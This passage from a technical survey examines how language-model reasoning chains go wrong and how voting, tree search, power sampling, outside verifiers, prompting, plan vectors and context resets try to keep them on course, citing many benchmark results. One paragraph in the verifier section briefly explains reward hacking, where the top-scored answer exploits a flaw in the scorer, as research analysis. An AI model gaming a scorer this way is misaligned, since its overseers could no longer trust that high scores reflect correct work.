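d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, examined more than a million chains from small Qwen and Llama models during reinforcement learning. GPT-4o looked for places where a model abandoned one strategy for another, and found them in 6.3% of the chains. These shifts did not become more helpful as training went on.

Chains with a shift in strategy were usually less accurate. When the smallest model worked on MATH problems, 14% of its chains with a shift were right, compared with 33% of those without one. Part of that gap arises because models shift more often on hard problems. Comparing runs on the same problem reduced the gap to about 8 percentage points.

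d'Aliberti and Ribeiro conclude that the shifts are symptoms of instability and not a way for models to correct themselves. The first part is plausible, but the second doesn't follow from the lower accuracy. As with underthinking, a chain may change strategy because it is already in trouble.

The paper also reports results for R1, but they are hard to interpret because the paper gives R1's rate of shifts as 5% in one place and at most 0.25% in another.

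Their second experiment is a better test of whether reconsidering helps. After each answer, they sent the smallest model a message telling it to wait and reconsider. Accuracy on the MATH problems rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Random changes alone can't explain the gain, because a fresh attempt without the message would on average have been no more accurate than the first.

When the model reconsidered its answers, it corrected 23% of the wrong ones and changed 23% of the right ones to wrong ones. Its accuracy rose because it had started with more wrong answers than right ones. If those rates stayed the same, repeated reconsideration would move its accuracy towards 50%, which would be an improvement for this model but a decline for one that started at 80%.

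### When more thinking lowers accuracy

The same balance between repairing and spoiling answers can explain why longer reasoning sometimes hurts. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers repeatedly told a model to wait and think more. Accuracy rose at first, then fell from 87.3% to 70.3% as the average reasoning chain grew from 1,100 to 15,980 tokens. In the recovery model, a drop to 70% or below means that the model is at most 2.3 times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

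The best reasoning length depends on how hard the problem is. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tracks changes in a model's answer and finds that overthinking begins at about 2,000 tokens on easy problems and 8,000 on hard ones. On easy problems there are fewer mistakes to fix, so further changes are more likely to do harm.

The effect of longer reasoning also varies by model. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports results on zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to fill in a grid. Claude Sonnet 3.7 became more accurate as its reasoning grew longer, while the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 showed no consistent trend. Several other models did worse with more reasoning on small grids but better on the largest.

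Many extra tokens only waste computation. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes this "verbose" overthinking from the harmful kind, in which the model replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Shortening the chain saves computation in both cases but improves accuracy only when the overthinking is harmful.

### How far above zero is recovery?

Judging by Kim and colleagues' counts, ordinary models that aren't prompted to reconsider recover about 1% of the chains that go wrong. If a typical chain has 100 steps left after its first mistake, the recovery rate r is only about 0.0001 per step. LeCun's assumption that errors are permanent is therefore nearly correct for these models, although many of them can recover when someone adds "Wait".

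Reasoning models are much better at recovering, at least on problems within their ability. To recover from 99% of planted errors over the same 100 steps, they would need an r of about 0.045, which is 450 times higher. Their recovery rate must be lower for natural errors on hard problems. In Ko and colleagues' experiment with small models, at most about a third of chains recovered from a sudden drop.

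No single value of r describes a model, because some errors are much harder to repair than others. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that two weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one. It suggests that a stronger model makes fewer shallow mistakes, so its remaining errors are deeper and harder to fix. A model can therefore become more accurate while its measured rate of self-correction falls.

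Finding an error is often the hardest part of correcting it. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) tests a method in which a model divides its reasoning into separate thoughts, looks for the first wrong one, and starts again from the thought before it. The method improved results by 20–40% when a perfect verifier checked the answers, and it still helped when the model judged its own answers.

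## Do voting, search and outside checks bring chains to the right answer?

Many methods generate several chains for the same question and choose among the answers instead of trying to repair a chain. The choice may depend on a vote, the model's own probabilities, or a verifier.

### Voting over whole answers

The simplest of these methods is self-consistency, or majority voting. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 chains for each question from Google's PaLM-540B and took the most common final answer. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 56.5% with one greedy chain to 74.4% with voting. They reasoned that correct chains reach the same answer even when their steps differ, while incorrect chains are less likely to reach the same answer.

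Suppose a question has two possible answers and each chain is right with probability p, independently of the others. A vote among five chains is right if at least three of them are:

P(vote is right) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If p is 60%, the vote is right 68% of the time. If p is 40%, it is right only 32% of the time.

| Number of chains | Each chain right 60% of the time | Each chain right 40% of the time |
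|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Voting therefore favours whichever answer the model gives most often. On a test where half the questions are of the 60% kind and half are of the 40% kind, one chain and a vote among 101 chains both score 50% on average, but the vote gets nearly the same questions wrong every time. Voting can thus turn variance into bias, whereas averaging leaves bias unchanged. Agreement across runs shows that an answer is typical of the model, but the answer may still be wrong.

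Most mathematics questions have many possible wrong answers, which helps the right answer win a vote. If 40% of chains in the pen problem end at £2, 20% at £1.96 and the rest at scattered amounts, £2 wins even though most chains are wrong. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) measured the level at which voting stops improving for several recent open models. FrontierScience-Olympiad is a set of difficult science problems.

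| Model and test | One chain | Voting, many chains |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT February 2026 | 58.9% | 76.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, FrontierScience-Olympiad | 33.8% | 50.0% |
| Ministral3-14B, AIME 2025 | 34.5% | 57.6% |
| Ministral3-14B, FrontierScience-Olympiad | 9.1% | 14.2% |

These gains are large for a method that adds no information from outside the model, so much of the error on these tests must be variance. But voting takes a lot of compute, and it works only when a program can tell whether two answers are the same, which is easy for numbers and hard for essays.

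### Weighting the votes

Weighting each chain's vote by the probability that the model gave the chain didn't help PaLM-540B. With the probabilities adjusted for length, the weighted vote scored 74.1%, against 74.4% for the plain vote. The model had given its right and wrong chains almost the same probability, so the weights did little to favor the right ones.

*Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a more local measure. Its method, DeepConf, scores the model's confidence at each token position. The formula is essentially the one Al-Khalili and colleagues later used to find branching points, but with the sign reversed, so a high score means that one token has nearly all the probability. One version of DeepConf averages these scores over the last 2,048 tokens of each of 512 chains, keeps the 10% of chains with the highest averages, and takes a weighted vote among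 them.

| Model and test | One chain | Plain vote | Weighted vote, top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 91.8% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 78.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 58.1% | 69.6% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 71.7% | 80.1% | 80.2% |

Each competition has 30 problems, so the rise from 97.0% to 99.9% is less than one problem, and the fall from 92.9% to 88.9% is slightly more than one. The figures are averages over 64 repetitions, but every repetition used the same 30 problems and drew from the same pool of chains. DeepSeek-8B's gain of about four problems is less likely to be due to chance. Fu and colleagues attribute the loss on HMMT to confidence in wrong answers, which filtering makes worse.

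The savings in computation are more consistent. Plain voting with 512 chains raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 68% to 82% but used 100 million extra tokens. Another version of DeepConf abandons a chain when its confidence falls too low and stops sampling once the answers largely agree. With GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, it used 84.7% fewer tokens than plain voting and was slightly more accurate.

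Later results vary. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) finds that, with 128 chains, weights like DeepConf's barely change the outcome unless the method also discards 90% of the chains. *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) weights chains by how confidence changes over the course of each chain, and reports an average improvement of 5.4% over plain voting and 1.7% over a DeepConf variant.

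A model can also state its confidence in words. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trains a model to do this and tests it on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, with 16 answers per question. A plain vote scored 78.6%, and a vote weighted by stated confidence scored 79.1%. Picking the single most confident answer scored lower than both, at 77.8%. An oracle that picked a right answer whenever the 16 included one scored 87.2%, so weighting gained only about half a point of the 8.6 points between the plain vote and the oracle.

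Iwase and colleagues judge answers by the model's behaviour instead of by probabilities. They cut each chain after three quarters of its length, have the model write the rest again, and check whether it reaches the same answer. On the science problems, GPT-OSS-120B reached the same answer 66% of the time when the original answer was right and 22% of the time when it was wrong. Their voting rule gives extra weight to answers that the model reaches again after the cut.

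With two possible answers, it is easy to see why this helps. If the second ending gives a different answer from the first, the pair adds the same weight to both sides and cancels out. Only matching pairs affect the result. With r_C for the rate at which right answers come back and r_W for the rate at which wrong ones do, the right answer wins a large vote if

p × r_C > (1 − p) × r_W

With the rates above, it needs p to be only slightly above 25%, instead of the usual 50%. But those rates are averages, and right answers come back less often on harder problems. On AIME 2025, the same model's wrong answers also came back 62% of the time, as one would expect if the mistake was often in the part of the chain that was kept.

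The method usually gave almost the full benefit of plain voting with fewer tokens. The median reduction was a factor of 4.6 and the largest was a factor of 21, counting the tokens in the extra endings.

### Is the right answer among the samples?

Voting fails when the right answer is rare, but a rare answer may still be there to find. If each chain is right with probability p, the chance that at least one of k chains is right is

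coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Coverage, also called Pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k sampled chains reaches the right answer. If each chain independently has a 1% chance of being right, coverage is 63% after 100 chains and over 99.99% after 1,000. If each chain has no chance of being right, coverage stays at zero however many are sampled.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 10,000 solutions per problem. Coverage over a whole test rose more slowly than the formula gives for a single p, because p varies between problems and is very small for some. It often followed a curve of the form exp(akᵇ), with a and b negative. Eight Pythia models failed every problem in CodeContests, a set of competitive programming tasks, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

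For problems with no automatic check, Brown and colleagues tried three methods: voting, picking the solution scored highest by a reward model (a network trained to rate answers), and voting weighted by those scores. The second row gives the result for the method that gained most from extra samples.

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH | 100 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| At least one right answer | 82.9% | 98.4% |
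| Right answer selected | 40.5% | 41.4% |

The model produced a right answer to nearly every problem, but the selection methods missed more than half of those answers. If an answer appears in only 1% of samples, drawing more samples does not make it the most common one. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) likewise notes that Pass@k shows only that the model can produce a correct chain, and that repeated runs may still settle on a stable but wrong consensus.

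Brown and colleagues read 105 of Llama's chains that had reached the listed answer to a GSM8K problem and found valid reasoning in over 90%, including most of those from problems the model rarely solved. This suggests that the rare successes were mostly not lucky guesses, so a verifier would have valid reasoning to detect.

In programming, tests can select a correct answer from many attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software repair tasks, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9% of problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. But the same tests picked the successful repair and determined the score. A programmer with a new bug would first have to write a test that passes only when the bug is fixed.

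Repeated sampling can also be cheap. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model cost $10.80 in total and solved 29.6% of the problems, while one attempt per problem with GPT-4o cost $39 in total and solved 24%. Repeated sampling depends on the random draw to make the attempts differ.

### Searching a tree of partial solutions

Sampling whole chains wastes computation on those that go wrong early. Tree search evaluates unfinished solutions and devotes more computation to the promising ones. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao et al., 2023) introduced the best-known version for language models. One of its tasks was the Game of 24, which requires combining four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24.

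Suppose the numbers are 4, 9, 10 and 13. The model first proposes several next steps, such as 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10, or 9 + 13 = 22, which leaves 4, 10 and 22. It then rates how likely each set of remaining numbers is to make 24. The program prompts the model for further steps from the sets with the highest ratings. If it tries 4 × 4 = 16, the remaining 10 and 16 cannot make 24, so it backtracks to 4, 4 and 10 and tries 10 − 4 = 6. That leaves 4 and 6, whose product is 24. Some versions keep several sets at once and drop the lowest-rated ones instead of backtracking.

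GPT-4 solved 4% of these puzzles with one chain of thought, 9% with a vote among 100 chains, and 74% with tree search. At least one of the 100 chains was right in 49% of puzzles, so tree search did better than even perfect selection among the chains would have, while generating a similar number of tokens. But the puzzle suits tree search unusually well, because it takes only three steps and a position can be judged from the remaining numbers alone.

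A five-step problem shows how good the scorer has to be. If the model gets each step right half the time, a whole chain is right 3.1% of the time, and ten chains with a perfect check at the end succeed 27% of the time. A search could use the same amount of text to propose ten versions of each step and keep one. It succeeds if the scorer picks a right version at every step. The table leaves out the computation used for scoring.

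| How often the scorer picks a right step | Search succeeds |
|---|---|
| 100% | 99.5% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 50% | 3% |

The search beats plain sampling only if the scorer is right at least 77% of the time. The scorer's errors accumulate with more steps in the way LeCun describes, because this search never returns to a step it has discarded. A search that keeps several candidates or backtracks can recover from some of these errors.

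Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) ran a similar comparison in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*. In plain sampling, they generated complete chains and chose the one with the highest average log-probability per token. In the search version, they ran 16 chains in parallel and, after every 64 tokens, kept the four most probable and replaced the rest with copies of those four.

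| Model and test | One chain | Choose among full chains | Select every 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 63.1% | 67.2% | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH500 | 75.4% | 77.0% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 41.7% | 43.8% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 31.4% | 32.2% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GPQA | 35.1% | 36.5% | 32.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA | 29.4% | 28.7% | 26.5% |

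On mathematics, early selection helped two models and made no difference to the third. On the science questions in GPQA, it did worse than a single chain for all three, though the differences are small for a test of 198 questions. A plausible explanation is that the probability a model assigns to a half-finished science argument is a poor predictor of whether its conclusion will be right, so early selection discards good chains.

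In *ThoughtProbe*, Wang and Xu (2025) trained a scorer on the network's internal values and used it to guide a search. With this search, Mistral-7B scored 38.2% on GSM8K, compared with 33.8% for Tree of Thoughts and 17.1% for voting. The scorer had learned to separate correct worked solutions from answers given without any working. A single chain scored 26.2% when the prompt told the model to think step by step, well above the voting result, so the voting runs apparently lacked that instruction. Some of the improvement may therefore come from getting the model to show its working. On another arithmetic test, the small model Phi-1.5 scored 83.9% with the same instruction, higher than with either search.

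A search can also branch only once. Al-Khalili and colleagues sampled 32 continuations from one point in a greedy chain and compared a vote among them with a vote among 32 separate chains. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B scored 81.8% with the single branching point and 80.1% with separate chains, and branching used 30% fewer tokens. But on GPQA, DeepSeek-8B scored 62.1% with branching, down from 66.9% with separate chains. All 32 continuations share the same opening, so a mistake in it affects every vote.

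Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *∇-Reasoner* that search methods often stop improving because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, while the scores that guide the search are noisy and often available only once a text is complete. More computation then lets the search explore more possible texts without making it clearer which ones to pursue.

### Sampling likely chains instead of likely tokens

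Another way to choose among chains is to favour those that the model considers probable as a whole. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed drawing from a sharpened distribution over complete texts, which they call the power distribution:

P_α(text) ∝ p(text)^α, with α greater than 1

Lowering the temperature has a different effect. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) explains that low temperature sharpens each choice of token locally, whereas the power distribution sharpens the probabilities of complete chains. Suppose a model can write only four texts. One begins with A and has a probability of 40%. The other three begin with B and have a probability of 20% each. The table compares a temperature of 0.5 with a power of 2.

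| Text | Original probability | Temperature 0.5 | Power distribution, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then X | 40% | 31% | 57% |
| B, then X | 20% | 23% | 14% |
| B, then Y | 20% | 23% | 14% |
| B, then Z | 20% | 23% | 14% |

B has a 60% probability of being the first token, so lowering the temperature makes it even more likely. The most probable complete text starts with A, so it becomes less likely than before. The power distribution squares the probability of each whole text, which favours A because B's probability is spread over many less probable continuations.

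Nobody can calculate this distribution directly, because that would require a sum over all possible texts. Karan and Du approximate it by repeated revision. Their program picks a random point in the current text, generates a new ending from there, and accepts the new version with probability

min{1, [p(new)/p(old)]^α × q(old)/q(new)}

Here q is the probability that the proposal method generates each ending. This factor corrects for the method proposing some endings more often than others. The program extends the text in blocks of 192 tokens and makes ten such attempts at each stage.

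Karan and Du's method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH500 from 49.6% with ordinary sampling to 74.8%, close to the 78.5% from reinforcement learning. But lowering the temperature to 0.25 gave 69.0% on its own, so most of the improvement came from ordinary sharpening of the token probabilities. The method also generated about 8.8 times as many tokens as a single chain. Karan and Du did not compare it with a vote among nine chains, which would have used about as many tokens.

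*Power-SMC* (2026) targets the same power distribution with a faster method that advances many chains together. It reports equal or better results in 13 of 16 comparisons. Talwar and colleagues reply that neither method gets close to the power distribution with a realistic amount of compute. In one of their tests, 64 chains produced by Power-SMC had only six distinct openings among them. They conclude that the methods work mainly by picking probable chains, which simpler selection methods can do about as well.

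The benefit also depends on the problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tests Karan and Du's method with Qwen3-4B-Base. On 90 older AIME problems, the method scored 10.0%, the same as ordinary sampling and slightly below greedy decoding. Across all the AIME problems, the share of outputs ending in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. This matches the earlier finding that a repetition becomes more likely to continue as the repeated text accumulates.

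### What can a verifier recognise?

A verifier has to recognise the rare right chain. It is sound if it never accepts a wrong answer and complete if it never rejects a right one, and the two kinds of error matter differently.

The simplest verifier is the model itself. In P(True), the model reads its own answer and the program records the probability it gives to the word "True". Iwase and colleagues measured how often such signals rank a right chain above a wrong one for the same problem, where guessing would give 50%. For GPT-OSS-120B on the science problems, P(True) scored 57%, while checking whether the model reaches the same answer again scored 72%. For the smaller Nemotron2-9B on AIME 2025, P(True) scored 72% and the repeat check 63%. A model's judgement of its own work can therefore be useful, but on hard problems it can be close to guessing.

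A trained reward model is useful for search because it can rate almost any text, including unfinished solutions. But it learns from examples and can be wrong about new ones. Brown and colleagues used a reward model that ranked high on a public test of reward models, yet the answers selected with it stopped improving after about 100 samples. It was a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters, so current ones may do better.

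The proof checker Lean accepts only valid proofs, and much of the AI-written mathematics of 2026 relies on its checks. With Lean selecting among its repeated attempts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved more formal mathematics problems than GPT-4o did in one attempt. But someone has to translate each problem into Lean's language first, and if the translation is wrong, Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

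Software tests are weaker because they check a program on only some inputs. Brown and colleagues found that the tests for 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems gave inconsistent results when run again on the same solution. They also tested solutions listed as correct for 122 CodeContests problems, and for 35 problems at least one of those solutions failed. Some tests accepted only one particular output where the problem allowed several. Repeated attempts then improve the chance of matching that arbitrary choice as well as the chance of writing a correct program.

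### More attempts also find the verifier's mistakes

Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and also accepts a fraction f of wrong ones. If each chain is right with probability p, the share of accepted answers that are right is

p / [p + (1 − p)f]

| Chance that one chain is right | f = 1% | f = 0.1% | f = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | 99% | 100% |
| 1% | 50% | 91% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 50% | 100% |

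The number of attempts does not appear in the formula. More attempts make it more likely that some answer will pass, but they don't make a passing answer more trustworthy. A verifier that is good enough for easy problems may therefore be nearly useless for hard ones, where repeated sampling could help most.

Choosing the highest score can be worse than accepting anything above a threshold. Among many thousands of candidates, the top score may belong to an answer that happens to exploit a flaw in the scorer. Researchers call this reward hacking. Wang, Cai and colleagues face the problem directly, because their method adjusts a text step by step to raise its score from a reward model. To keep it from becoming unlike anything the reward model can judge, they also require the text to be probable for the language model, and maximise

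λ × reward(text) + ln p(text)

where λ sets the balance between the two.

A model can also make its answers more probable without making them more correct. When Talwar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to match the power distribution closely, it collapsed into very short answers. Each additional token multiplies the probability of a text by a number no greater than one, so short texts have an advantage whether or not they are right. The less accurate sampling methods had avoided this failure because they never got close enough to the power distribution. The same training gave the best results in the comparison, 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already learned to write answers of a reasonable length.

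### LLM-Modulo

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) make the best-known case for outside verifiers in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. They argue that autoregressive models cannot plan reliably or check their own plans, but are good at suggesting candidates. In their framework, a set of critics examines each plan the language model proposes. Sound software checks hard requirements, such as whether each action is possible at its point in the plan, while other language models may judge style. The program adds any objections to the prompt and asks for a new plan, until the critics accept one or the attempts run out. An accepted plan therefore meets every requirement that the sound critics check, even if the model that wrote it is unreliable.

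One experiment paired GPT-4 with a standard plan checker. In Blocksworld, where the task is to restack blocks in a given order, GPT-4 found a valid plan for 82% of problems within 15 rounds. In a delivery task, it reached 70%. When the experimenters replaced the names of the blocks and actions with misleading words but left the logic unchanged, it succeeded on only about 10%. The checker was as reliable as before, but GPT-4 rarely proposed a valid plan.

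Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks*, found that a sound verifier gave large gains, while self-criticism made results much worse. Most of the verifier's benefit remained when the program only asked the model to try again, so it isn't clear how much the verifier's objections contribute. The process looks a lot like repeated sampling with a good way to recognise success.

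Reasoning models soon weakened the claim that language models can't plan without such help. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), the same three researchers report that OpenAI's o1-preview, without an outside checker, solved 97.8% of ordinary Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of those with misleading names. It solved about 24% of larger problems that needed at least 20 steps. The model is now two years old, so the 24% result is little evidence of current limits, but the 97.8% result shows that a model doesn't always need an outside checker when it answers.

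Kambhampati replies that reinforcement learning builds the verifier's signal into the model, so part of the improvement did come from outside, during training. This is fair, but it makes the claim about outside remedies much weaker. If outside help during training counts, then almost any reliable model satisfies the claim, including one that later works alone. A practical argument about guarantees remains. The output of a model that is right 97.8% of the time doesn't show which 2.2% of its plans are wrong, but a sound checker can identify them.

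## Do prompts, plans and resets keep a long task on course?

Voting and search choose among chains or partial solutions. Other methods try to keep a single attempt on course while the model works, by changing the instructions, the network's internal values, the text of the chain, or how much text the model works from at once.

### Instructions and worked examples

The simplest method is a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) tested this on three ordinary models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The prompt raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points on GSM8K and MATH, but by at most 4.6 points on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Kurtulush suggests that a single pass of the network is enough to answer most of the multiple-choice questions, though the models may also have seen them in training. Anand and colleagues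 describe a meta-analysis of more than 100 papers that found a similar pattern.

These gains come from getting the model to write a chain of thought at all. Many newer models do so without being asked, so a prompt has less to add. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared several prompts on GSM8K using greedy decoding. Mathstral is a model trained for mathematics. For prompts with worked examples, the table gives the best result among the different numbers of examples tried.

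| Prompt | Mathstral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 83.8% | 88.6% | 67.3% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 86.1% | 90.9% | 81.4% |
| Examples from the dataset | 74.2% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| Examples the model wrote itself | 85.5% | 91.6% | 84.4% |

Examples from the dataset lowered Mathstral's score by almost ten points, while examples in its own style did little harm. Pushkin and colleagues conclude that imitating someone else's style and format distracts a model that already reasons in steps. They report that Qwen lost about five points, but its best score with dataset examples was only one point below its score with no examples.

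A required format can also make a model look worse than it is. With one dataset example in the prompt, a program that searched for answers in the dataset's format scored Qwen at 3.0%. When the researchers instead asked Qwen to state its final answer separately, it scored 86.9%.

None of these three is a reasoning model, and there is little direct evidence about current ones. In the closest test, Sinha and colleagues told Qwen3 reasoning models to check their running total at each turn, which barely helped. A general instruction to plan or check probably adds little once training has made a model do both. Instructions that supply missing facts or a required procedure could still help.

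### Plans in words and plans in vectors

A plan could keep a chain of reasoning on course by setting the method before the calculation starts. *PILOT* tests this by having a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, write a short strategy for each problem without seeing the answer. The strategy then goes into the prompt of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. In a second test, *PILOT* trains the smaller model to write its own strategy before solving the problem.

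The paper's own method gives the model a plan as a vector of numbers. To make the training data, the researchers found problems that the small model failed alone but solved with a written strategy. They ran each problem and strategy through the model and averaged its internal values over the strategy's tokens at one layer. They then trained a small additional network to predict this average from the problem alone. When the model answers a new question, it needs no help from a stronger model. The predicted vector replaces the internal values of a placeholder token after the question, and later tokens can draw on it through attention.

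| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | AIMO (83 competition problems) | GSM8K | HumanEval (programming) | MBPP (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 71.0% | 43.4% | 88.3% | 71.3% | 57.6% |
| Plan from a stronger model | 72.6% | 43.4% | 89.3% | 73.3% | 54.0% |
| Trained to write a plan first | 72.2% | 42.2% | 88.0% | 70.8% | 55.0% |
| Plan as a vector | 75.2% | 45.1% | 89.2% | 77.4% | 61.6% |

Written plans made little difference on mathematics and lowered the score on one of the programming tests. The vector did better on four of the five tests and added only 0.2% to the running time. It helped a smaller model more, raising Qwen2.5-1.5B's MATH500 score from 43.2% to 52.1%.

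Part of that gain comes from ordinary training. The researchers trained the 1.5B model on the same filtered problems with LoRA, a standard method that adjusts a small number of added parameters, and the model reached 47.2%. A version of the vector method that did not adapt the vector to each question reached 47.7%. Adapting the vector to each question therefore accounts for about half of the 8.9-point gain.

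The paper describes the effect as stabilising the chain, but it measures only whether the final answer is right. All these tests used greedy decoding, so the gain must come from lower bias.

### Editing the chain as the model writes it

*Answer Engineering* tries to correct a chain before a mistake can affect later steps. Its example is sudden hearing loss, which can be sensorineural (caused by a problem in the inner ear or nerve) or conductive (caused by something stopping sound from reaching the inner ear). Sensorineural loss needs prompt treatment, and an answer counts as correct if it recommends steroids for that type but not for conductive loss. Doctors can tell the two apart with the Weber test, in which a patient with hearing loss in one ear hears a tuning fork more loudly in the good ear if the loss is sensorineural and in the bad ear if it is conductive.

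A program checks the chain for phrases listed in its rules. Suppose the patient's left ear is affected, the sound is louder in the right ear, and the model starts to write that the loss is conductive. The program goes back to the start of that passage, generates several alternatives, and keeps the most probable one that breaks no rule. Other rules replace a phrase the model has already written or insert a required statement. The model then continues from the edited text as if it had written all of it.

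The researchers tested a medical model with 8 billion parameters on 1,000 invented cases of each kind, generated from templates.

| | Sensorineural cases right | Conductive cases right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction to reason | 54.5% | 1.6% | 28.1% |
| Step-by-step instruction | 25.1% | 58.9% | 42.0% |
| Step-by-step, with edits | 83.5% | 77.9% | 80.7% |

Always recommending steroids would average 50%, and the model scored below that until the program edited its chains. The step-by-step instruction raised the average but more than halved the score on the patients who needed treatment. Prompts can move errors from one group of cases to another, which a single average would not show.

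Partial versions of the method helped much less with the sensorineural cases. Checking steps as the model wrote them gave 40.3%, and replacing or inserting phrases without those checks gave 33.7%. The full method made about 17 edits per sensorineural case and took 2.8 times as long as unedited reasoning. It corrected 610 wrong answers in this group and made 26 correct ones wrong. When editing failed, the model had often settled on a diagnosis early and returned to it after each edit.

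The method used greedy decoding, so these errors were also bias. The edits worked because the rules contained medical knowledge that the model had not applied. One rule adds that sensorineural loss needs urgent treatment, which nearly supplies the answer, although no rule inserts the word "steroids". The improvement on conductive cases shows that the rules did more than push the model towards treatment. But someone has to write such rules for each procedure, and templated cases may be much easier to cover than real patients' records.

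### Liao's experiments with segments

The methods discussed so far keep the reasoning in one continuous chain. Liao concludes from the critical length in Theorem A that long tasks need to be split into shorter segments with resets between them, and offers three experiments in support.

The first simulates an agent that must guess one exact sequence of actions, and it doesn't use a language model. With four possible actions at each of twelve steps, a guess is right about once in 17 million (4¹²) tries. Liao then divides the sequence with landmarks that show the agent when it has completed a segment. With three segments of four steps, the agent needs about 3 × 4⁴ = 768 tries on average. If it misses one landmark, two of the segments merge and it needs about 66,000 tries.

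Landmarks give the agent information about the task, because on reaching one it learns that its last four actions were right. Liao instead takes the simulation as evidence that shorter segments help without adding such information. But if the agent paused every four steps without learning whether its actions were right, it would still need 17 million tries. The simulation shows that it helps to check partial results, which is also what makes tree search work.

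The second experiment is meant to separate instability from task difficulty. An agent only has to walk forward along a line from 0 to L. With some probability a step goes backwards instead, and a second kind of noise reverses the previous action. One version of the agent also resets periodically. Liao describes this set-up but reports no results from it.

Judging by simple arithmetic, the outcome would depend on the time limit. If 10% of steps go backwards and there is no other noise, the agent advances 0.8 places per step on average and covers 100 places in about 125 steps, so it is slower but still finishes if the limit allows. If the limit is exactly 100 steps, it succeeds only about 0.003% of the time, because no step can go backwards. The experimenter chooses the amount of noise, so the result would not measure how much noise a language model has.

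The third experiment uses real models, Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o, to navigate TextWorld, a text-based game. With both models, the agent with resets visited more places and retraced its steps less often than the ordinary agent. Liao doesn't report whether it completed more tasks.

Along with the resets, the program stopped the agent from repeating a move within a segment, which alone could explain the result. To make the comparison fair, Liao stored each model's reply to a given room and set of available actions and reused it whenever the same situation came up. If the stored replies are to go east from the kitchen to the hall and west from the hall to the kitchen, the ordinary agent will walk between them forever, while an agent that can't repeat a move has to try something else. The loop comes from reusing replies, so it would occur even if the model didn't drift as its text grew longer.

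None of the three experiments measures a critical length for a language model. GPT-5 added lists of 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, so segments aren't necessary for every task of more than a few hundred steps. Liao could reply that GPT-5's critical length is longer, but the claim is hard to test without a way to predict that length in advance.

### Keeping only recent turns

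The running-sum task provides better evidence for resets. Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns in Gemma3-12B's context. The fewer turns they kept, the longer the model added correctly.

A shorter history contains fewer of the model's own mistakes, so it should reduce self-conditioning. Shorter input also helps by itself, and this test does not separate the two effects. The window can't repair a mistake already in the total, because the latest turn contains the wrong total and the model continues from it.

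Deleting old turns is safe here because the latest total contains all the earlier information the model needs. In Serval's ledger task, the model had to recognise codes from up to 300 entries earlier, so a short window would have made some questions unanswerable. Sinha and colleagues accept that a fixed window suits only tasks that don't depend on distant text. Other tasks need a way to select which parts of the history to keep.

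### A million steps without an error

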